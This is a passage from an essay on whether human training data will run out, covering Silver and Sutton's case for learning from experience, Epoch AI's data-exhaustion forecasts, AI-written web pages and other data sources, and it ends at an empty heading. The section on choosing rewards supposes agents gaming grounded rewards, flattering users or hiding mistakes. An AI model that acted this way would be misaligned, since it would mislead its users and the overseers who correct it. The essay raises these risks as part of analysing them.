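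An AI company could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or agree to use it only for that owner. Davidson admits that bargaining might fail, and imagines three sandwich companies that each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits reach $5, but the third company controls something scarce and takes $4, which leaves the two sellers with less than before. So even if all three agreed to sell for $3 each, any one of them could make $4 by holding out. Still, a company whose rival has adopted AI will find it hard to refuse for long. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

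Self-driving cars are a reason to expect AI to take longer to learn some jobs. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limited how quickly each version could learn. Optimists point out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, so a better learner would need far less data than these cars did. But a company would still have to show that its car was safe before putting it on public roads, which takes a lot of driving however quickly the car learned.

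## The case that AI can learn from its own experience instead

Reed and Davidson disagree about how much the shortage of human data will slow AI down. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that developers should mostly stop depending on such data. David Silver led reinforcement learning (RL) research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard RL textbook. They agree with sceptics that a system that copies people can become competent at many things but probably can't become superhuman in many important areas. They conclude that AI should learn by acting and seeing what happens, and that systems trained this way will surpass people, though a sceptic could take the same limits as a reason to expect progress to stall.

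The essay also says that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, but it gives no measurements to support this. Its main argument would still hold if more data were available, because new theorems and technologies go beyond what people have written down.

Whatever replaces human data has to improve as the learner does. A learner would soon outgrow a fixed procedure for generating synthetic data, whereas a stronger agent makes better attempts and so produces better experience to learn from. The essay's example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with software that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human proofs were only about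 a thousandth of the total, but AlphaProof still started from them, and few other fields have a comparable checker.

### Four changes to training

Most language models work in short episodes, and little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want each agent to keep learning from a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and exercise through a wearable device and accept a step that does no good this week if it helps by the end of the year. Patel's idea of continual learning is similar, but Silver and Sutton put more weight on long-term goals.

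An agent with such a goal needs some way to tell how it is doing before the result arrives. RL has an old tool for this, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton published in 1988, the agent corrects its estimate at every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\bigr]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimate for the situation at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives next, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a tutoring agent expects its student to score 60 in an exam, tries a new exercise, and then expects 65. It can start to favour that exercise months before the exam. Training on human preferences made value functions less necessary because people judged each answer immediately,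 but the essay argues for bringing them back.

Agents would also be able to do and observe more. Language models have mostly exchanged text with users, but the agents described in the essay would also operate computers, run programs, point telescopes and control laboratory robots. Models first learned to use software tools largely from human examples. Increasingly, they learn by running code and observing the result, so their own attempts replace human demonstrations. That would address Reed's complaint that most writing describes tasks without recording the steps, because an agent that does a task also records the steps.

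Rewards would change too. In preference tuning, a person picks the better answer without finding out what would happen if someone acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and say it usually puts a firm ceiling on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater doesn't appreciate. This ceiling is probably higher than they suggest because, as Davidson points out, people can often recognise a solution they couldn't have found.

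The essay proposes replacing prejudgement with grounded rewards, which come from measuring what happened. An AI tutor's reward could be exam results, and an AI materials scientist's could be the strength of a new material in a simulator. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than approving the recipe beforehand. The essay therefore acknowledges that human data and experience overlap.

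The last change is to reasoning. Today's models reason by writing out intermediate steps in human language, and developers have often trained those steps to resemble human reasoning. The essay says that more efficient ways of thinking surely exist, and that models that copy people also copy their mistakes. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by running experiments. The essay proposes that agents learn how to think from what works, and that they learn a world model that predicts the effects of their actions. A health agent could use one to compare the likely effects of recommending a gym or a podcast, then correct the model if the user's heart rate didn't change as predicted.

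### Why RL gave way to human text

RL from experience is older than language models. According to the essay, developers moved away from it because its early successes in simulators didn't carry over to open-ended problems with unclear goals. Programs had mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, where the rules are fixed and the reward is precise. Human text covered an enormous range of tasks, so most developers switched to it. On this account, they gained breadth but lost the ability to discover new knowledge, which AlphaZero had shown by finding new strategies in chess and Go.

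Silver and Sutton think developers can now have both, because language models have begun to operate computers and RL has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. They would build on today's systems, which learned from human text, so the essay doesn't show that an agent could start without that text.

### Silver's company and related work

Silver is now trying something close to that. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*. The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia, Google and the British government also invested. The company aims to build a "superlearner", a system that would teach itself everything from simple movements to major intellectual advances without data from people.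 In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the Sequoia partners Huang and Lin say the system will use no pre-training.

Besides investing money, the British government's Sovereign AI programme says it is giving the startups it supports, including Ineffable, access to the country's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June, Ineffable also chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

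By September, Silver had added six people with the title of cofounder. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, four had worked with him at DeepMind, and three of those had helped build AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. Much of this impressive record comes from games, and according to the essay, RL stalled when researchers tried to extend it beyond simulators. Human text then supplied the missing breadth, so Ineffable, which plans to do without that text, needs another source. The investment shows that wealthy backers take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

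Other companies have adopted parts of the programme. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models. Tworek also thinks continuous learning is one of the last important pieces AI lacks.

An earlier DeepMind project is closer to self-improvement. According to the newsletter post *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, Silver said in an interview that his group had used RL to discover new RL algorithms, and that the result outperformed every algorithm people had designed. If so, trial and error can improve the learning method itself, at least where a computer can quickly test each candidate. Silver's claim doesn't extend to the rest of AI research.

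### Waiting for results

The most obvious objection to learning from experience, which Silver and Sutton raise themselves, is that the real world is slow. Even if AI helps to design a drug, they write, the trials can't happen overnight, and this "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. They list the delay among the safety benefits of their approach. They argue that AI can pass human level without much more human data, but because of this delay, their essay gives little support to forecasts in which AI does so in every field within months.

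Running many agents at once would speed up learning on some tasks. Suppose an agent needed 100 million attempts to master a task, as many as the proofs AlphaProof generated, and each attempt took a day. Ten thousand agents would need about 27 years, but a million would need only 100 days. A company with enough customers could collect experience this quickly. If each attempt took a year to produce a result, though, even a million agents would have to wait a year for the first results they could learn from. These examples fit Reed's view that progress depends on deployment, although a learner that needed far fewer attempts would change the estimates.

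Value functions and world models can shorten the wait for real results by letting an agent learn from predictions. But the predictions also have to come from experience, and they are least reliable for untried strategies, which are the ones that might take an agent beyond human knowledge. Reed's example of a new product shows the difficulty. A world model trained on past sales might predict demand for a slightly cheaper phone, but it would have much less relevant data for a kind of device that customers had never seen.

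The delay that the essay describes matters much less for AI research itself, since companies can test new training methods on their own chips. It could therefore do little to slow a software intelligence explosion, but still slow the resulting systems' later work in medicine, manufacturing or politics.

### Choosing what to reward

Grounded rewards are also hard to specify, because what is easy to measure is rarely all that someone wants. For a user who asks to get fitter, the essay suggests combining heart rate, sleep and step count. An agent could improve all three while ignoring the user's sore knee. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach tricks for passing exams. For an agent meant to reduce global warming, the essay suggests measuring carbon dioxide, but one agent's effect on the atmosphere would usually be too small to separate from other influences. The essay's list of possible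 signals also includes profit and likes, which companies already pursue with mixed results for their users.

Silver and Sutton answer that the reward doesn't have to stay fixed. A neural network could read both the measurements and the user's conversations with the agent, then output the reward as a single number. The user's feedback would adjust this network over time. They describe the scheme as optimisation at two levels, which in symbols is roughly

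$$\max_{\phi} F(\pi_{\phi}), \qquad \pi_{\phi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r_{\phi}(x_t)\Bigr]$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that earns the most reward $r_{\phi}$ from what it observes, $x_t$. At the upper level, training adjusts $\phi$, the settings of the reward network, so that the resulting behaviour gets the best feedback $F$ from the user. If the user complained about the knee, training would lower the reward for steps. This way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

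The essay compares this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when they see someone gaming the system. It argues that in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward before the machine got that far. But it says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as there is none when people set the goals.

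This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that users notice quickly, such as a bad cake that gets a bad review the same day. But if harm from medical advice takes ten years to appear, the correction comes ten years late, and the problem of slow experience returns. An agent trained to earn good feedback might also learn to flatter its user or hide its mistakes. The essay concedes that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. Both would make errors in the reward harder to catch while the agents were becoming more capable.

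### Whether existing data would be enough

The AI researcher David Rein claimed in May 2026 that existing datasets would suffice for superintelligence, given good enough algorithms. If he is right, new experience matters less. His reply to the sceptics differs from the argument that AI can learn from its own experience, because he denies that the supply of human data limits how capable AI can become.

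One reason to take the claim seriously is that different learners get different amounts out of the same evidence. No scientist has read more than a tiny fraction of the scientific literature, and people probably haven't found every useful connection in it. Discoveries have come from old data before. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A system that found many such explanations would go beyond human knowledge without making new observations. It would need an algorithm that did more than predict what a person would write next, because in 1914 that prediction would have been based on Newton's theory.

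But old data can't settle every question. Someone who had read every book written by 1700 couldn't have worked out quantum mechanics, because nobody had yet made the measurements it explains. Rein's claim is most plausible for mathematics, which needs no observations, and for sciences with large stores of unexplained measurements.

A system might still count as superintelligent if it reasoned far better than people from what they already know, and then collected whatever information was missing. But the claim depends on the algorithms being "good enough", and there is no estimate of how hard such algorithms would be to find. Automated researchers would have to start the search with today's inefficient learning methods.

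## How much human text exists and when training will have used it

The most detailed estimate of when training will have used up the supply of human text comes from *Will we run out of data?*, an Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). In their median estimate, the largest training set would equal the stock of public text written by people in 2028.

### Counting the text on the web

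The estimate starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Its size in tokens in year $y$ is

$$S(y) = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{\,y-2024}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages in 2024, $B$ is the average number of bytes of plain text per page, $T$ is the number of tokens per byte, and $g$ is the yearly growth rate.

To estimate $N$, the researchers took 100 words, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web pages, and checked how many results Google reported for it. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Part of the uncertainty arises because Google's website shows only about half as many results as the software interface they used.

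An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in every input and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users have produced over the years and got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including closed platforms. The indexed web would then be about a sixth of the total.

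New writing adds little to the existing supply. The paper allows for growth of 0 to 10 percent a year, partly because Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade. People keep adding pages, but 2 to 16 percent of links stop working each year.

Most web text is also too low in quality to be worth training on. In one experiment that the paper cites, the best model was trained on roughly the highest-quality tenth of a raw web crawl, and adding the rest didn't help. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. If a fifth were usable, the 510 trillion tokens would shrink to about 100 trillion.

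### What repeated passes add

Developers can get more out of this text by training on it more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 44 billion tokens four times over, and the second was trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The first model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

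With more passes the benefit fades, roughly according to this formula:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $D'$ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The estimate of $R^{*}$ was about 15. Four passes through a text are therefore about as useful as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

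The formula is too optimistic about many passes over the same text, because some models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training. The largest of these runs processed only 900 billion tokens, so applying the formula at the scale that matters here is also an extrapolation. $R^{*}$ also depends on the kind of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the same formula to study diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing words instead of always predicting the next one, and found that they benefit more from repeated text.

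Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition would multiply the value of the text by at most five, a gain that requires between five and six passes according to the formula. A fourfold gain would turn 100 trillion tokens of filtered text into an effective stock of about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary of the paper rounds this to 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

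### When demand catches up

From about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, the researchers found that training sets had grown 2.4 times a year. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Growing from there to 400 trillion takes

$$\frac{\ln(400/10)}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years,}$$

which gives 2028. The size of the stock matters surprisingly little to this result. If there were ten times as much text, it would last only another 2.6 years, and if half of it turned out to be unusable, the date would come forward by less than ten months.

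The published forecast combines this trend with a second projection based on computing power. Under the compute-optimal rule, a training run of $C$ operations should use $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$ tokens. Together the two projections give an 80 percent chance that a single training set will equal the effective stock between 2026 and 2032. That training run would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations.

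Developers often exceed 20 tokens per parameter. If they use five times that ratio with the same compute, they need $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as much text and use up the stock about a year earlier. Epoch AI also considered a hundredfold ratio, which would have used up the stock by 2025, but no published training set came close to doing so.

### Why the first forecast was wrong

In the much more pessimistic 2022 version of the analysis, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected low-quality text to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050.

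An earlier estimate put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half of it would be curated material such as books and scientific papers. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By then other research had shown that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. The finding that models can learn from several passes over the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

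The supply of usable text depends on technique as well as on how much people write, and better technique could enlarge it again. But less room remains for such gains. If developers already use a fifth of the indexed web, a method that made every page equally useful would increase the stock fivefold. With the amount of text used in training growing 2.4 times a year, that increase would last less than two years.

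Even in 2022 the forecasters didn't treat the shortage as decisive. Epoch AI's staff, when polled, gave about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### Training sets in 2026

The 2026 to 2032 range has begun, but reported training sets are still far below 400 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports 15.5 trillion. The table compares these with earlier models from Epoch AI's database. Its last column shows how large training sets would have become if they had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year after Llama 3.

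| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend from Llama 3 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 100 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 115 |

The trend held for a year and then seems to have stopped. Epoch AI's data page gives an even faster historical rate for language models, 3.7 times a year. At that rate, training sets would have exceeded 250 trillion tokens by June 2026. One entry in Epoch's database, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fits rapid growth. But the same table lists 23 trillion for a smaller version released on the same day, with no explanation for the gap.

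The numbers aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI tries to leave out repeated tokens, as Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains, while technical reports often give the total number a model processed. Llama 4 was also trained on images. Token counts also depend on how a program splits the text, and Motif 3's 12.5 trillion would be more than 15 trillion with other common methods. Looking at each version of a model separately can also hide some growth. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). None of these corrections is nearly as large as the threefold gap between DeepSeek-V4 and the trend.

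A bigger problem is that the companies with the most computing power rarely publish this information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 33 trillion tokens took about $10^{25}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about fifty times as many. A compute-optimal run with that many operations would use about 41 trillion tokens.

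Epoch AI also finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a training run would reach $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations in mid-2028, just under three years later. The compute projection therefore still supports the original median, provided the extra compute goes into pre-training. If much of it goes into RL, the date would be later. The largest published training sets held 33 to 36 trillion tokens in mid-2026, and if growth returned to 2.4 times a year, they would reach 400 trillion in 2029.

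### Has AI reached "peak data"?

Some prominent people in the field say the text has already run out. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference that AI had reached "peak data". A month later Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said AI training had used up basically all of human knowledge during 2024.

Taken literally, Musk's remark was wrong. The largest disclosed training set in Epoch AI's table at the time was Qwen2.5's, at 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion that remain after filtering. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, doubled the size of its training set within months of the remark.

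It is easier to defend the narrower claim that developers who depend on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, may well be close to using up its good text. Many developers start from this archive, which Villalobos and colleagues estimate contains about 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent of that is usable, it provides 13 to 52 trillion tokens of good text, and the largest published training sets are within this range. To go further, these developers would have to collect more pages, loosen their filters or train on the same text again.

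But DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed 33 trillion tokens from a collection of more than 32 trillion, so it used each token about once on average. Three more passes would have helped almost as much as 90 trillion new tokens. DeepSeek would have needed four times the computing power, which suggests that text was not the main limit on that model.

Sutskever's broader point was that computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. Epoch AI's figures support this point. It estimates that demand for training data more than doubles each year, while the supply grows by at most 10%.

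### Closed and AI-written pages

The forecasts count all the text that exists, which is more than a company can lawfully or easily get. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI and Google were paying for access to some of it, including posts on the discussion site Reddit and articles from news publishers. Semafor put the value of such contracts in the millions. The contracts mainly provide good conversations, recent material and legal safety rather than volume. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever posted on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, which is less than 2 percent of DeepSeek-V4's collection.

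Paying people to write new text wouldn't close the gap either. The same paper calculates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. For general pre-training, that much text would delay the shortage by about a year.

Meanwhile, people are using AI to write much of what they add to the web. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl through a program that detects AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

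News reports gave more attention to a higher number. International Business Times Australia's *A Third of Web Pages Published Since ChatGPT's Launch* says that more than a third of the pages published since November 2022 show such signs. The figure, 35 percent, covers only pages whose publication date Pew could detect. InfoCom's *Pew* (2026), a Greek report on the study, says these recent, dated pages make up just 10 to 15 percent of each sample and aren't a random selection of the web. News sites and blogs usually print dates, for example, while shop pages often don't, so the true share among all new pages could be higher or lower.

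Other estimates are as high or higher, though they measure different things. According to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, the marketing firm Graphite classified 49.9 percent of new English articles in early 2026 as mainly AI-generated. A preprint from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford found that 35 percent of new websites by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted. All three groups relied at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. The two detector versions Pew used agreed on 96 percent of the pages it checked with both, but they could make the same mistakes. Pew's method also doesn't distinguish articles that people wrote and then polished with AI from articles that AI wrote entirely.

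AI writing has had only a small effect on the supply of human text so far. Removing 10 percent of pages would bring the date of full use forward by about six weeks. Older pages are still available in archives, and AI writing is much rarer on some valuable sites. Pew found signs of it on 9.35 percent of .com pages in the first half of 2026, but on only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Filtering may be the larger problem. DeepSeek already filters out mass-produced and templated web pages because it worries about their effect on a model, and every such filter also discards some pages that people wrote.

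### Languages with little text

Most languages already face a shortage of training text. English accounts for about 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, though Villalobos and colleagues cite another estimate that it makes up only 20 percent of the web. After filtering, one public web collection has on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. By the usual rule for matching model size to training data, that is enough to train a model with about 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models people use today.

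With 100 million tokens of training data, Muennighoff and colleagues got the best results from models 20 to 60 times larger than the rule recommends, trained for roughly 20 to 60 passes over the data. This cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times as much compute.

Chinese is a much larger language than these, but Chinese developers face a version of the same problem if they want a model to have as much knowledge of Chinese sources as of English ones. But they haven't had to rely on Chinese text alone. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have two of the three largest training sets in the table, and DeepSeek enlarged its multilingual collection for V4 to capture lesser-known facts from different cultures. Most of what a model learns about mathematics or programming from English text is also useful in Chinese. A shortage of Chinese text is more likely to cause gaps in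 a model's knowledge of local law, literature or everyday life, which English pages rarely cover.

### After the text is used up

After a training set reached the effective stock, developers could still improve models by making them larger while the text stayed fixed. Epoch AI calculates that, before the gains level off, this could bring as much improvement as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. The larger models would be expensive to run.

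The scaling formula also suggests that the remaining text would improve models less than its volume implies. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the data penalty falls from about 0.075 at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to 0.024 at DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion, and would fall to about 0.009 at 400 trillion. By this estimate, developers have already gained most of the improvement that more text of the same kind can bring. However, the constants come from much smaller models, and a small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

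Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models at the end of the decade to use 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was written. It says that finding enough data may be difficult but "should be surmountable" with synthetic data and other media such as images. Compute-optimal training with 1,000 times the compute needs about 32 times as much data. If Grok 4's 41 trillion tokens are the starting point, such a run in 2030 would need about 1,300 trillion tokens. That is three to four times the effective stock, so most of the data would have to be something other than public human text.

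## Whether images, video, private records and recorded work can fill the gap

In theory, images and video could supply the 1,300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion, compared with 510 trillion for all the text on the indexed web. Private messages and closed websites would add more than 1,700 trillion. The researchers still conclude that none of this would delay a shortage for long. AI companies have begun paying for a much smaller source, the records people leave when they do office work.

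### Turning pictures into tokens

To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues had to estimate how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to. By one earlier estimate, an image has at least as much information as about three tokens of text. But the programs that prepare images for a neural network often use hundreds of tokens per image, many of them probably redundant. The researchers took the geometric mean of the two figures, which for 3 and 300 is $\sqrt{3 \times 300} = 30$ tokens per image.

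The published estimate assumes that people took a couple of trillion pictures a year for ten years. Two trillion a year would give 600 trillion tokens, twice the published figure of 300 trillion, while one trillion a year would match it. The assumed number of tokens per picture matters far more. Using 3 tokens instead of 30 would shrink the published figure to 30 trillion, and using 300 would raise it to 3,000 trillion. The estimate also includes pictures that never leave their owners' phones.

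The video estimate starts from YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. If each second counts as one picture, ten years of uploads come to 300 trillion tokens. The paper gives 100 trillion instead, apparently by mistake, and then scales up because YouTube accounts for only 7 percent of internet traffic. Starting from 300 trillion, the total for all video would be about 4,300 trillion tokens instead of 1,350 trillion.

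Even the lower figure may be far too high. One second of video usually looks almost the same as the next, so treating each second as a new picture counts much of the same information repeatedly. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the useful information might be in the speech. People speak at most about 160 words a minute, or roughly 3 tokens a second. If only speech counted, and someone spoke throughout every video, ten years of YouTube would contain a little over 30 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek-V4's training collection.

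Video is easy to produce. Manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and a year of recording from all of them would produce about a thousand times as much video as the web holds. Astronomy and genomics already have roughly a thousand times as much data as the web has text, though much of it is repetition and noise. A year of footage from an empty car park would add almost a billion tokens at the paper's rate for converting video to tokens, but a model would learn almost nothing from it.

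### Whether one kind of data helps with another

Extra images make up for missing text only if training on them also makes a model better at text tasks, an effect researchers call transfer. Transfer is possible because a model can convert pictures and words into the same kind of internal numbers and process both with the same parameters. A model trained on videos of thousands of people pouring water might learn to judge better when a glass will overflow, as children presumably do by watching, and use that to answer a written question. But a network has a limited number of parameters, and those it uses to represent the texture of grass are not available for grammar, so adding pictures could make a model worse at text.

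One way to measure transfer is to train one model on text alone and another on the same text plus images, then compare their loss on new text. If the second model does better, researchers can work out how much extra text the first would have needed to catch up. Call the result $\tau$, the number of text tokens that one token of the other data replaces. If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, a stock $V$ of other data delays the date when developers use up a text stock $S$ by

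$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1 + \tau V/S)}{\ln 2.4} \text{ years.}$$

All the images and video in the published estimate would extend the supply of training data by about 20 months if $\tau = 1$, and by about four months if $\tau = 0.1$.

The evidence that $\tau$ is above zero is encouraging but thin. In 2023 Aghajanyan and colleagues tested several kinds of data and, as Villalobos and colleagues report, found some synergy when they trained models on equal parts text and one other kind. A developer who had run out of text would be using several times as much video as text, and the benefit could well fade as the share of video rose. Villalobos and colleagues describe their own case for other data sources as mostly qualitative and call for experiments to measure transfer.

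Leading models already train on images, but developers would include them even if they did nothing for the model's writing or reasoning, because users want to ask questions about photographs and charts. The practice therefore doesn't show whether images can make up for a shortage of text. A convincing test would use problems stated entirely in words, since better answers about pictures would show only that the model had become better at interpreting images.

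Video may be more useful for covering skills that text leaves out. A repair video shows somebody doing the task, which partly answers Reed's complaint that most writing only describes tasks. But people mostly upload what others might want to watch, so very few have posted a full day of routine work such as processing insurance claims. Video also leaves out much of what a worker senses and thinks, such as how tight a bolt feels or why they stop turning it.

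### Private text

Search engines can't index most of what people write. Much of it is on platforms that require a login, such as Facebook and Instagram, or in messaging apps. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount on closed platforms by working out the total for each of a few well-known sites and dividing it by the site's share of internet traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users have written about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, and the site gets 3.6 percent of traffic, which suggests about 3,000 trillion tokens for all platforms. The same method gives 1,370 trillion using Twitter's figures and 140 trillion using Reddit's. The researchers settled on a geometric average of 760 trillion and say the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

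For messages, they started from the 100 billion a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. At 4.5 tokens each, these come to about 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. The true number may be 50% higher, because the average message in their sample had 5.66 words, which should be about 7 tokens.

The researchers add closed platforms and messages to a high estimate for the indexed web and get about 3,000 trillion tokens. They calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The table applies the formula above to each source separately, starting with 510 trillion tokens of web text and assuming that developers could use the same share of every source after filtering.

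| Source | Stock (trillion tokens) | Delay if as useful as web text | Delay if a tenth as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 | 6 months | 1 month |
| Video | 1,350 | 18 months | 3 months |
| Closed platforms | 760 | 13 months | 2 months |
| Messaging apps | 1,000 | 15 months | 2 months |
| All four | 3,410 | 28 months | 7 months |

These delays would be longer if training sets kept growing more slowly than 2.4 times a year, as the published ones have done lately. But no developer could get all this data, because rival companies own the platforms. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens would give Meta a delay of only about two and a half months, and Meta can't read WhatsApp messages because the app encrypts them. Villalobos and colleagues call training on private messages a grave violation of users' privacy, expect legal challenges, and warn that a model could reveal personal details to strangers.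 They also think social media posts are probably much worse training material than ordinary web pages.

### Recording people at work

Even small amounts of private work records could be useful, because they cover skills that public text doesn't. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras, and calculates that within four months AI would have 300 years of experience of that job. The calculation is right, since 1,000 people working for four months put in about 333 years, or roughly eight 40-year careers.

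A thousand four-month recordings can still miss results that take years to appear, which eight full careers would show. A recruiter's recording might show her hiring ten people but not which of them were still doing well two years later. The method suits work that finishes quickly, such as preparing a tax return. Recording a thousand people in each of a thousand distinct jobs would also take a million volunteers. Davidson accepts that AI would have to learn a skill specific to one role more slowly, by shadowing the one person who has it.

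How useful 333 years of recordings would be depends on the system learning from them. At 30 tokens a second, the working hours in those recordings come to about 70 billion tokens, close to the 60 billion tokens of instruction data used to train the Laguna coding models after pre-training. But the Laguna data was text prepared for training, and raw recordings are much harder to learn from. A recording might show an accountant opening a spreadsheet, looking at it for two minutes and changing one cell. Someone would still have to work out why she changed it and whether she was right. Davidson assumes a future system that learns from messy experience as well as a person does, which would avoid much of this work.

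Transformer reports that recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for today's systems to use without further work. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." McIntyre has an interest in this view because he sells practice environments, an alternative to raw recordings, but Reed similarly predicted that a first attempt to learn from recordings of TSMC's staff would fail.

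### Meta's attempt

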